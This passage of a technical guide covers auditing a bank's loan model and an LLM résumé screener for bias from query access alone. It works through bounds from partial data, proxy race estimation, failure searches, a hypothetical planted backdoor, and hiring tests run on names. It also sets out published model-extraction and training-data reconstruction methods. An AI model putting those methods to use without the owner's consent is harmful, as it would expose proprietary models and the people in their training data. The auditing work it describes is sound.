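An auditor can also create a gap by accident. Suppose a model ignores age and approves anyone with at least 10 years in their job. The auditor picks an age, then draws a job length, with every length possible at that age equally likely. A 30-year-old can have 0 to 14 years in the job, and 5 of those 15 values lead to approval, or 33%. A 60-year-old can have 0 to 44 years, and 35 of those 45 values lead to approval, or 78%. Real 60-year-olds probably do have longer job histories than 30-year-olds, but the size of this 44-point gap comes from the auditor's decision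 to make all possible job lengths equally likely.

Themis can calculate apparent discrimination if the user supplies an operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use. It reports no confidence level for this score. Galhotra and colleagues explain that the score is only as reliable as the developers' belief that the profile represents real use.

### Bounds from partial knowledge

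The auditor may know something about the applicants without knowing their full distribution. A linear programme can turn such knowledge into limits on the gap. This is a calculation that finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are p_A(x) and p_B(x), the shares of groups A and B with details x:

minimise, then maximise: Σ p_A(x) f(x, A) − Σ p_B(x) f(x, B)

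subject to:

- p_A(x) ≥ 0 and p_B(x) ≥ 0 for every x
- Σ p_A(x) = 1 and Σ p_B(x) = 1
- every known fact about the applicants, as a linear equation or inequality

In words, the auditor considers all the populations that fit the known facts and finds the smallest and largest gap among them.

In the two-group example, the unknowns reduce to a and b. Suppose the bank discloses that half its applicants belong to each group and that 55% of all applicants have high incomes. Then (a + b)/2 = 0.55, so b = 1.1 − a. Because b can't exceed 1, a must be at least 0.1. Substituting for b gives

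gap = 0.6a − 0.4(1.1 − a) − 0.1 = a − 0.54

As a goes from 0.1 to 1, the gap goes from −44 to +46 points. Knowing the total has barely narrowed the range.

Limits on each group's share help much more. If public statistics justify assuming that 50–70% of group A and 40–60% of group B have high incomes, then a must be between 0.5 and 0.7, and the gap must be between −4 and +16 points. If a survey also shows that high incomes are at least 10 points more common in group A, then a − b ≥ 0.1. Because a + b = 1.1, a must then be at least 0.6.

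| Facts, each added to those above | Possible gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | −50 to +50 points |
| Groups of equal size; 55% of all applicants have high incomes | −44 to +46 points |
| 50–70% of A and 40–60% of B have high incomes | −4 to +16 points |
| High incomes are at least 10 points more common in A | +6 to +16 points |

The auditor can now say that group A has the higher approval rate without having seen any real applications. Iterative proportional fitting would have produced one population instead of a range. Starting from equal cells and using only the totals, it would assign high incomes to 55% of each group and estimate the gap at 1 point, without showing that gaps of −44 and +46 points were also possible.

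The bounds are reliable only if the facts used to compute them are accurate. If the public statistics describe the wrong population, the true gap may lie outside the bounds.

The loan model also has some 15 billion possible applications for each sex. That is far too many unknowns to handle separately, so the auditor has to merge the applications into cells, such as "employed, income £20,000–£30,000". If a cell contains both approvals and refusals, the approval rate of the real people in it could be anything from 0 to 100%. A public table of employment status by sex would therefore leave the range of possible gaps at −100 to +100 points if the model approves some applications and refuses others in every cell. Public statistics narrow the range only if they cover the variables that largely determine the decision. The order rules that the bank agreed to can help. If the model obeys such a rule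 for every variable that differs within a cell, approval of the least favourable application in the cell implies approval of all the others.

### Combining separate datasets

Auditors often have data in two tables that they cannot join person by person. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) studies this case where, for example, one table has decisions and postcodes and the other has postcodes and protected attributes.

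Suppose 60% of the applicants in one postcode are women and the bank approves 70% of all applicants there. The share of applicants who are both female and approved must then lie between 30% and 60%. In general, if s is the share of women and r is the approval rate, the limits are max(0, s + r − 1) and min(s, r), which statisticians call the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds.

At the lower limit, the bank approves half the women and all the men. At the upper limit, it approves all the women and only 10 of every 40 men, or 25%. Women's approval rate minus men's can therefore be anything from −50 to +75 percentage points. Kallus and colleagues find these limits for each value of the linking variable and combine the results.

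Even with unlimited data, the two tables provably don't determine the gap if, for some values of the linking variable, both the group and the decision remain uncertain. A test of the method used a sample of 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011–2012, linking the tables by county, income or both. Applicants had reported their own race, so the intervals could be compared with the true gaps. All the intervals contained the true gap, but they were wide, and none ruled out a gap of zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would hardly have narrowed them.

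Query access removes one of the two uncertainties. If the linking variables include every model input and the model has no random element, querying the model reveals its decision for each combination of their values. By the same theorem, the gap is then fully determined. But to calculate it, the auditor would need to know how often each combination occurs among female and male applicants, and that distribution is unknown.

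The independence assumption described earlier for combining tables would also give a single answer. Kallus and colleagues consider it too unrealistic in many cases, because a postcode or a surname is unlikely to capture every connection between race and the decision.

Two 2025 papers tested how well such assumptions work. In the first, Ramineni and colleagues built synthetic records by combining tables that shared one variable. They trained classifiers on one table and compared the classifiers' fairness on the synthetic records with their fairness on real ones. The smallest error in the ratio of the two groups' favourable-outcome rates was 0.002 for sex in the Adult data and 0.015 for sex in the German credit data, and errors for age were larger. These are the best results from several ways of splitting and rejoining the data, and an auditor without real records couldn't tell which way would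 be best.

The assumption about how the tables fit together can change the size of the error. In the second paper, Ramineni and colleagues measured the error in the same ratio for a decision tree on the Adult data, and it was 0.047 under one assumption and 0.162 under another. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, the error was 0.001 or less under both.

The second paper also drops these assumptions and calculates every gap that the tables allow. The simulated bank has data on savings and occupation, a public table covers occupation and ethnicity, and each variable has two values. The proportion of people in each of the eight combinations is unknown. The tables supply six independent equations, which leaves two unknowns free. The method tries many values for these two and records the gap each time.

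Ramineni and colleagues tested this on 25,000 simulated cases, made from 1,000 random populations and classifiers with 25 versions of the tables for each. They distorted 24 of the 25 versions so that the two sources disagreed. The true gap was inside the calculated range every time, but this is less impressive because the range was 57 points wide on average.

They also used the average of all the possible gaps as a single estimate. Its mean error over the 25,000 cases was −0.2 points, which they take as evidence that the estimate is reasonably accurate. But positive and negative errors cancel in that mean, and individual errors had a spread of ±15 points. An auditor who examines one bank should expect an error closer to 15 points than to 0.2. The populations were also drawn at random rather than real, and they had only three two-valued variables, far fewer than the loan model has.

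Wide bounds can still be enough for a regulator to act on. On the Adult data, every possible value of the ratio was below 0.8, the threshold below which US employment regulators see possible evidence of discriminatory impact. The loan auditor can't use this method either, because it also requires the company's own table of inputs.

### When nobody has recorded the group

Sometimes even the company doesn't know which group each person belongs to. Kallus and colleagues note that US lenders may not collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Analysts often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address with census data to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group.

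Individual estimates are often wrong. *STRATA* (2025) cites an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters, and notes that BISG often classifies members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. These people might be more likely than others in their group to get a loan, so the errors can distort the gap as well as add noise.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites an example from 2017–2019 small-business loan applications on Lendio, an online marketplace. The estimated approval gap was 1.4 percentage points with BISG and 2.3 points with race probabilities derived from images. Neither estimate uses self-reported race, so the 2.3-point figure may also be inaccurate.

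*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) reports that errors in estimated race can bias measured gaps in either direction, so a correction that always enlarges the gap wouldn't be safe. Uncertain labels also obscure the composition of small groups. In an example from *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a group of cases that is really 95% one race appears to be 86%.

Using the probabilities themselves is better than assigning each person to their most likely group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working measurement system, uses probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories. It acknowledges that errors in these probabilities can still carry over into the estimated gaps.

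### Reweighting old queries

If the auditor eventually learns P, the answers to earlier queries may still be useful. The approval rate is also equal to

Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × f(x)

because Q(x) cancels. The auditor can therefore multiply each answer by the weight P(x)/Q(x) and take the average.

Suppose the auditor sent 1,000 applications for group A in the two-group example, half with low incomes and half with high incomes. The model approved 100 of the low-income applications and 400 of the high-income ones, for an overall approval rate of 50%. The auditor then learns that 80% of real applicants in group A have high incomes. To match the real shares, the auditor weights high-income applications by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and low-income applications by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The corrected approval rate is (400 × 1.6 + 100 × 0.4)/1,000 = 68%, the same as in the table above.

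The weights include P, so the auditor still needs to know P. The method also fails if Q never produces some of the applications that real people submit, because the auditor then has no answers to weight for those people. GPT-4.1's survey records, which contained nobody without health insurance, would have this problem. If the missing people make up 10% of real applicants and the model approves 60% of everyone else, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 54% to 64%.

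Extreme weights cause trouble even if Q covers everything. Suppose 99% of real applicants fall in a region that receives only 1% of the auditor's draws. Each draw in that region gets a weight of 99, and each draw elsewhere gets a weight of about 0.01. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 10,000 draws, 100 of them in the region, this comes to about 102. Nearly all the other queries are wasted.

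The waste grows quickly with the number of variables. If most real applicants fall within one fifth of the range of each of the five numerical variables, a uniform Q gives that region a probability of (1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125, so only about three of 10,000 draws would land there. The loan auditor can send a thousand queries a second, so drawing new applications from P would be better than reweighting old ones. Reweighting is more useful when the bank has already closed the API or charges for each query.

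### Accuracy, calibration and error rates

Measures of correctness require a third ingredient. Let r(x) be the share of applicants with details x who would repay a loan. If approving someone who would repay and refusing someone who wouldn't both count as correct, then

accuracy = Σ P(x) [f(x) r(x) + (1 − f(x))(1 − r(x))]

The auditor can query f(x), but r(x) is a fact about people and not about the model. Knowing P perfectly wouldn't supply it.

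Suppose the auditor knows that the model approves 50 of 100 women and that 60 of the 100 would repay, but not which ones. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds also apply here, so between 10 and 50 of the approved women would repay. The true positive rate, the share of those who would repay that the model approves, is therefore between 17% and 83%, and accuracy is between 10% and 90%. If the figures for men are the same, the approval gap is zero, but the gap in true positive rates could be anywhere from −67 to +67 percentage points.

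The mortgage data had the same limitation. The records didn't show who later defaulted, so Kallus and colleagues could study only the gap in approval rates. Ramineni and colleagues did compare error rates in their first paper, but the table that stood in for the company's records included the true outcomes.

Calibration depends on real outcomes and on the real input distribution, and the auditor has neither. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the applicants it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. The auditor can easily find invented applications that get this score, but they have no repayment records. Applicants with very different details can also get the same score, and if some kinds of applicant repay more often than others, the share who repay depends on how common each kind is.

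*Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) lists five common fairness criteria for models that return a number, such as an interest rate. Two compare only the groups' predictions, either their averages or their whole distributions. The other three compare or limit prediction errors, so they also require the true values. All five require the real distribution of cases within each group.

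Even the bank can't calculate the true positive rate, because it doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid. It can only compare repayment among approved women and approved men.

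## Searching for failures and fitting a copy of the model

An auditor without real records can't measure how often the loan model is wrong, but can still search for failures, meaning answers that break a rule the bank has accepted. For example, if the bank agrees that its model should never approve a loan larger than the applicant's income and savings combined, then even one such approval is a failure, whoever the bank's real applicants are.

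In a random search, the auditor draws applications from Q and checks each of the model's answers against the rule. If one answer in 10,000 breaks the rule, finding the first failure takes 10,000 draws on average. A random search doesn't use near misses to guide later draws.

Local search uses near misses. The auditor starts from a seed, such as a refused application for a loan larger than the applicant's income and savings, and tries small changes to it. Moving each of the five numerical variables one step up or down, trying the three other employment statuses and switching the sex takes 14 queries. The auditor keeps the change that raises the score most without making the loan affordable, and repeats this until the model approves the loan. If no change raises the score, the auditor starts again from another seed.

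If the score varies smoothly, the auditor can estimate its slope for every variable, as MAFT does when searching for flipped pairs, and then change several variables at once. This fails on a decision tree, whose score is constant within each region, and when the API returns only decisions. In the second case, the auditor can instead measure how much more income the applicant would need for approval, which takes about ten queries per measurement.

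Some rules are narrow enough to check completely. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model ever approves a £50,000 loan for an unemployed person with no income. If the bank records 0 years in the job for the unemployed, only sex, age and savings can vary, which leaves 2 × 73 × 101 = 14,746 applications. The auditor can send them all in 15 seconds. If the model rejects every one, that proves it never approves such a loan.

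Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant because there are so many possible ones, and that methods that only query the model are unreliable for finding rare failures. An auditor who can see inside a neural network can calculate exact gradients and search much more efficiently. Their argument is strongest for systems such as language models, which accept almost any text. A model with seven input variables is far easier to search.

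### Whether a failure matters

Once the auditor has found a failure and reproduced it by sending the same application again, they have proven that the failure exists. How much the failure matters depends on whether anyone could submit such an application and how much it differs from the applications people do submit.

Suppose the search finds that the model lends £46,000 to an 87-year-old self-employed man with 50 years in his job, £3,000 in income and £2,000 in savings. The rules about impossible inputs don't exclude him, but he is unusual. The auditor can't calculate his distance from the nearest real applicant, but can replace his extreme values with ordinary ones, one at a time, and check whether the failure remains. If the model also lends £46,000 to a 40-year-old with five years in the job and the same finances, the problem isn't confined to the very old. If it lends that much on those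 finances only to people over 85, the failure probably affects few applicants, though somebody who knows the bank's customers would have to confirm that.

### When the search finds nothing

Suppose the auditor draws n applications independently from Q, having fixed n in advance, and none of them fails. If the true failure rate under Q is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time satisfies

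(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 10,000 draws and no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate under Q is below 0.03%. A local search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because the auditor chose each application based on earlier answers.

A rate of 0.03% can still include serious failures. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in the model, a secret rule that approves any request for exactly £13,000 from an applicant with exactly £77,000 in savings. The schema allows 50 amounts and 101 levels of savings, so one uniform draw in 5,050 triggers the rule, and 10,000 draws miss it 14% of the time. If the rule also requires an income of exactly £58,000, the draws miss it 99% of the time. People who know about the backdoor will use it deliberately, so it is a risk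 even if past applicants rarely triggered it.

The bound can be carried over to real applicants if the auditor knows how much more common an application can be under P than under Q. Suppose P(x) is never more than k times Q(x). With B(x) equal to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,

failure rate under P = Σ P(x) B(x) ≤ k × Σ Q(x) B(x)

so the bound becomes 3k/n. With 10,000 draws it is 0.03% if k = 1 and 3% if k = 100. Once k exceeds about 3,300, the bound passes 100% and is useless.

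If Q is uniform, k becomes very large when real applicants occupy a small part of the permitted ranges. If they all fall in a region that receives a share v of the draws, k must be at least 1/v, because the real applicants' probabilities add up to 1 within that region. The table shows the effect on k when they occupy the same fraction of the range of each of the five numerical variables.

| Part of each range that real applicants occupy | Smallest possible k | Bound from 10,000 draws | Draws for a 1% bound |
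| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1 | 0.03% | 300 |
| Half | 32 | 1% | 9,600 |
| Two fifths | 98 | 3% | 29,300 |
| One fifth | 3,125 | 94% | 937,500 |
| One tenth | 100,000 | none | 30 million |

These figures assume that real applicants are spread evenly within their region, and any clustering makes k larger. For example, if one combination of values accounts for one in a million real applications, k is at least 30,000, because a uniform Q produces that combination once in 30 billion draws.

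The loan auditor can run many of these searches, since 30 million queries take a little over eight hours. Justifying k is harder, because k is a claim about P and no query can confirm it. A lending expert might say that k is below 3,000 for all but 2% of applicants. The bound is then 3k/n plus 2 percentage points, in case the model fails for all of the exceptions.

The auditor can also lower k by choosing a better Q, for example by drawing half the applications uniformly and half from a population built on public statistics. The k for this mixture is at most twice the smaller of the values for the two sources alone. Poor public statistics can therefore at most double k compared with drawing every application uniformly, while good ones can lower it.

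### Estimating the worst case

The 3/n bound limits how often failures occur, but not how severe they are. Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, estimate severity with the statistics that hydrologists use to predict a hundred-year flood from a shorter record. They change a person's race, measure how much the model's probability of a favourable outcome changes, and fit a curve to the largest changes. The curve predicts the largest change to expect in a given number of cases, which can be larger than any they observed.

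In one example, a neural network trained on the Adult data was retrained with a method for reducing bias. The usual measure of group bias, which averages the gaps in two error rates, fell from 0.05 to 0.02. But the largest change expected in 2,000 cases rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people. Across the experiments, methods for reducing bias made the worst case significantly worse 35% of the time.

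Monjezi and colleagues train generators on real data to produce test cases, which the loan auditor can't do. The auditor could apply the same statistics to draws from Q, but "the largest change in 2,000 cases" would then refer to invented cases. The method also assumes that the extremes follow a regular pattern, so it wouldn't predict a backdoor.

### Copying a logistic regression

The auditor can use the answers from the bank's model to build a copy, called a surrogate, and study that offline instead of searching the model directly. Koshiyama and colleagues list surrogate explanations at Level 3 and model extraction, security researchers' term for copying a model, at Level 6. But in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied several kinds of model exactly or almost exactly using only queries. They called this an attack because the model's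 owner hadn't agreed to it, so an auditor should get the bank's written consent first.

A logistic regression is the easiest model to copy. It multiplies each variable by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. With two variables,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1x1 + w2x2 + b))

Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w1x1 + w2x2 + b

Each exact probability therefore gives one linear equation in the unknowns w1, w2 and b. A model with d variables has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them.

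Let x1 be income and x2 savings, both in units of £10,000, and suppose the auditor sends three applications.

| Income | Savings | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £0 | £0 | 0.1192 | −2.0 |
| £10,000 | £0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| £0 | £10,000 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The first row gives b = −2. The second gives w1 = −1 − (−2) = 1, and the third gives w2 = −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5. The auditor can then calculate the model's output for any applicant. An applicant with £30,000 in income and £20,000 in savings has a sum of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, which gives a probability of 88%.

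The three points must not lie on a straight line. If the auditor had raised income and savings together, sending £0 and £0, then £10,000 and £10,000, then £20,000 and £20,000, the answers would show only that w1 + w2 = 1.5. With more variables, the points must not all lie on one hyperplane. If the API rounded its answers to two decimal places, the same calculation would give a savings weight of 0.48 instead of 0.5, and the auditor would need more queries, spaced further apart, to correct the error.

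Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy a logistic regression this way, and the copies matched the originals on every input they tested. The loan model has nine variables, of which five are numerical, one is sex, and three are yes-or-no variables for employment status. Ten queries would be enough if the bank uses a plain logistic regression on these inputs. The auditor can check that assumption by comparing the copy's answers with the model's on more random applications.

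If the model doesn't return probabilities, the auditor has to find points where its decision changes and work out the weights from them. For the same models, this took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with probabilities.

### Copying trees

A decision tree sends each application through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "income above £27,000?", to an end point called a leaf. Every application that reaches the same leaf gets the same answer. Because a tree has no equation to solve, Tramèr and colleagues copied it by using the label and confidence score returned with each answer to recognise the leaf. They started from one application, varied each variable over its range, and used repeated halving to find the values at which the leaf changed. They then explored each new leaf in the same way.

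The method works perfectly if every leaf returns a different combination of label and confidence. If two leaves return the same combination, the search can overlook the boundary between them and miss whatever lies beyond it. The table shows the results for five trees that users of BigML, a machine-learning service, had made public.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct answers | Queries | Agreement on uniform inputs | Agreement on real test data |
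| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| US tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 12,888 | 99.90% | 99.13% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 86.40% | 92.45% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 100.00% | 87.20% |

Tramèr and colleagues usually needed fewer queries and made better copies when they could leave variables blank, which BigML allowed. For the spam tree, this raised the copy's agreement with the original on real data to 99.70%.

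More recently, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, developed a method that provably copies trees and random forests exactly. It requires an API that also returns counterfactuals. A counterfactual is the most similar input that would get a different decision, for example "the same application with an income of £28,000". The method works as follows:

1. Send the application at the centre of the permitted ranges and ask for its counterfactual.
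2. Divide the ranges in two at the value that the counterfactual reveals.
3. Repeat within each part, asking only for counterfactuals inside that part.
4. When a part contains no counterfactual, every application in it gets the same decision, and the auditor records it as a leaf.

This usually took far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' method, often by orders of magnitude. In the worst case, though, the number of queries is roughly the number of split points on each variable multiplied together. Ten split points on each of five variables could require about 100,000 queries.

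Lenders have reason to offer counterfactuals, which show a refused applicant what would have to change. But few are likely to offer the exact nearest one within any region the customer names. In the experiments, a solver with full access to the model supplied these. Copies made from ordinary counterfactuals are approximate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, lists one method that reached about 93% agreement on the Adult data with 1,000 queries, when the attacker also knew the distribution of each variable.

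Without explanations, the usual approach is to invent many inputs, record the model's answers and train a new model on them. *First to Possess His Statistics* (2021) generates the inputs from public figures, such as the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each variable, and reports copies comparable to those from an attack using real training records. The loan auditor has the minimum and maximum from the schema and might find the rest in public statistics. *TabKD* (2026) warns that methods developed for images may not transfer well to tables, which mix different types of variable, or to tree ensembles, which have no gradients to follow. It also criticises an earlier method for tables because it doesn't cover combinations of variables systematically and can keep producing similar inputs. A covering array would therefore be a sensible starting point.

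### Copying neural networks

Neural networks have far more unknown parameters. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 parameters by sending it 11,125 queries and training a new network to return the same probabilities. The copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs.

Copying a network from decisions alone is much harder, and cryptographers now study the problem because networks resemble some ciphers. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report what they believe is the first full demonstration on trained networks with several layers. They copied image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The smaller networks took about 5 billion queries, which would take two months at the loan auditor's speed. The larger ones took about 106 billion, which would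 take more than three years.

The loan auditor could send all 30 billion possible applications in less time than fitting the larger copies would take. The method also wouldn't work on the bank's API, because the auditor would need to know the network's structure and send inputs with many decimal places, whereas the bank accepts only whole years and, in our example, steps of £1,000.

Deep layers are also still hard to recover in larger networks. Even with privileged access to gradients and internal values, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer of their largest artificial network when it used ReLU, the common type of neuron that outputs zero for any negative input. They recovered 51 to 57 neurons when the network used a variant that lets a little of the negative signal through.

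### Agreement under Q and under P

A copy can agree with the original on every invented input and still be wrong about many real ones. The spam tree in the table agreed with its copy on all 10,000 uniform inputs, so by the 3/n rule the two disagree on less than 0.03% of the input space. Yet they disagreed on 12.8% of real emails. Real emails must therefore fall in the regions that the copy got wrong at least 400 times as often as uniform inputs do. The copy of the steak-survey tree did better on real data than on uniform inputs, so the auditor can't assume that uniform inputs always understate a copy's error.

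The same question arises for Ito and colleagues, who report 98.5–100% agreement on random noise, although the networks classify pictures of digits and clothing. Their count of recovered neurons also excludes neurons that were active on at most 1% of noise inputs. Some of those neurons could be active much more often on real pictures.

If the surrogate is simpler than the model, Q affects both what the surrogate learns and its measured accuracy. In the earlier savings example, the effect of a larger request depends on the applicant's savings. A surrogate that adds up separate contributions from each variable can't represent that interaction. Whether it shows larger requests raising or lowering the score depends on the applications used to train it, as with partial dependence.

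### Uses for an exact copy

Even an exact copy contains no information about who applies for loans, so the auditor can't calculate the group gap from the copy alone. But the auditor can use it to answer questions about P later without new queries. If a court orders the bank to release its applicants' records two years after the API closes, the auditor can run those records through the copy and calculate the gap the old model would have produced. This avoids the problems with reweighting, because the copy can produce an output for any applicant, including those Q never generated.

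The auditor can use an approximate copy in the same way if they can put an upper limit on its error rate on real cases. If the copy disagrees with the original on at most 2% of the women and 1% of the men, the calculated gap is within 3 percentage points of the true one. The auditor would need some real records with the bank's original decisions to establish those limits.

An exact copy can also prove that a failure doesn't exist, which a search that finds nothing can't do. If the bank's model is a logistic regression and the weight for sex is zero, the decisions are the same in all 15 billion matched pairs. If the model is a decision tree, the auditor can check every branch for a test on sex. The proof requires evidence that the copy is exact. Khouna and colleagues' method provides that evidence if the counterfactuals are truthful and are the nearest ones. With the ten-query method, the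 auditor assumes that the model is a logistic regression, and random checks can support that assumption only up to the 3/n bound.

### Distill-and-Compare

Some auditors instead have real data but cannot query the model. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) studied this case in *Distill-and-Compare*. They train two models on real records that show both the score each person received and what later happened to them. The mimic model predicts the score, and the other model predicts the true outcome. Both add up a separate curve for each variable, so subtracting one model's curve from the other's shows where the scores differ from what the outcomes would justify.

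The method was tested on systems whose workings were partly public. A simple score for finding weapons in New York police stops gives 3, 1 and 1 points for three circumstances, and the mimic model recovered those numbers. For a Chicago police score, the mimic model gave weight to the eight variables the police said they used and none to the eight they said they didn't.

Tan and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The score assigned more risk to African Americans and to women than the recorded outcomes justified, though they caution that past discrimination may have biased those outcomes. Only 3% of the records were for people aged 18 to 20 and 0.5% for people over 70, so the curves are less reliable at those ages. Tan and colleagues infer that the data probably also lacked some of the variables COMPAS uses, because the two models'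 errors tended to be large for the same people.

The loan auditor can build a better mimic model than this in some respects, since they can send a million applications from 18-year-olds and the schema already lists every variable. But they can't build the outcome model, because they don't have repayment records. A mimic model might show that the bank's scores fall sharply after age 70, but it can't show whether older customers repay less often.

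### What the answers reveal about training data

An auditor can sometimes learn about a model's training data from its answers. When Tramèr and colleagues tested Amazon's service, it divided each numerical variable into bins holding equal numbers of training records and gave each bin its own weight. The model's answers jumped at the edges of the bins, so the positions of the jumps showed how the training data were distributed. If the bank's model had five such income bins, with edges at £16,000, £23,000, £31,000 and £45,000, the auditor would know that about a fifth of the training records had incomes of £16,000 or less.

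This would be the only information about real people that the loan auditor got from queries. It would barely narrow the range of possible gaps between the sexes, because it describes the training data rather than the bank's applicants and covers one variable at a time with both sexes combined.

Other models can expose individuals. Kernel models store some of their training records and compare each new input with them. Tramèr and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits and recovered recognisable versions of digits from it. They also copied a face-recognition model and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable images of all 40 people in the original's training data. Making the copy took about 41,000 queries, compared with an estimated 800,000 to reconstruct the faces by querying the original directly. *Cutpurse* (2026) cites evidence that explanations based on individual variables increase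 the risk by making it easier to tell who was in the training data.

Testing whether a particular person was in the training data is called membership inference. Koshiyama and colleagues place it at Level 3 because the tester needs real records, and the loan auditor has only invented ones. If the auditor reconstructed a plausible customer from the model's answers, only the bank could confirm that this person exists. If the attempt fails, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the result depends on how good the attack is rather than on random draws. A better attack might succeed with the same answers.

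## Language models and invented prompts

Suppose the bank also uses a language model to screen applicants for accounts assistant jobs. The model receives a job advert, a résumé and some instructions, and answers "yes" or "no" to an interview. As with the loan model, the auditor can submit applications and read the answers, but there is no schema because the input is free text. A 300-word text drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10¹²⁰⁰ forms. Nearly all of them are nonsense, so uniform random draws are useless.

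The auditor can create a schema by writing a template, which is a fixed text with slots to fill in. For example, "NAME has QUALIFICATION and is asking for a salary of AMOUNT" has three slots. Once the auditor lists the permitted values for each slot, grids, random draws and covering arrays work as before.

But the fixed text can also affect the answer, through its wording, its length and whatever surrounds the slots, and nobody has a list of the alternatives. An auditor who sends 10,000 applications from one template samples the slot values 10,000 times but the wording only once. If the auditor uses the bank's own recruitment system, the model at least receives the bank's real instructions. An auditor with access only to the underlying model, through its maker's API, has to invent the instructions too.

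### A hiring test

To find out whether the model treats White-sounding and Black-sounding names differently, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Write a résumé template and list the slot values. Four qualifications, five lengths of experience, five previous jobs and four sets of skills make 400 résumés.
2. For each résumé, draw one White-sounding and one Black-sounding name from lists that researchers have checked for how people perceive them. This turns each résumé into a matched pair.
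3. Send each of the 800 versions five times, in random order and always in a new conversation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same résumé can get different answers.
4. For each résumé, subtract the share of "yes" answers under the Black-sounding name from the share under the White-sounding name. The average of the 400 differences is the estimated gap.
5. Divide the standard deviation of the differences by √400 to get the standard error, and multiply that by 1.96 to get the 95% margin.

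If the average difference is 4 percentage points and the standard deviation is 33 points, the standard error is 33/20 = 1.65 points and the margin of error is 3.2 points. The true difference is therefore probably between 0.8 and 7.2 points.

More repeats would narrow this range, but only to a limit. Suppose each version has about a 50% chance of a "yes", and the true gap varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 10 points. With m repeats, the variance of a résumé's difference is 0.1² + 0.5/m. Five repeats give a variance of 0.11, hence the standard deviation of 33 points. Twenty repeats would cut the margin of error to 1.8 points, but no number of repeats could bring it below 1 point. Adding résumés reduces the error from both variation between résumés and variation between repeats, so an auditor who can run more queries should write more résumés first.

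The result describes only résumés made from this template, for this job, with these names and instructions. But the bank's real applicants write their résumés in many ways, and their names go with different schools and addresses. If the lists contain only a few names, one unusual name can also influence the result, so the auditor should recalculate the gap, leaving out one name at a time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large test of this kind on 14 models. They took 6,006 real job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs. They set each model to give its most likely answer and asked once per candidate, so only the flipped pairs contribute to the gap. If b pairs favour the White-sounding name, c favour the Black-sounding name and n is the number of pairs, then

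gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43. Pairs that share a posting aren't independent, so Gao and colleagues also calculated the interval by resampling whole postings and got the same result.

The 13 newer models either had no clear gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only pre-2024 model they tested. They also used a single prompt for every model.

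### Adding realistic context

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that adding detail to the fixed part of a prompt can produce a bias that a simpler test misses. They gave models the résumés of IT workers under different names, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a short prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was less than 2 percentage points for all four open models.

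They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same text. Deleting the passages about diversity made little difference.

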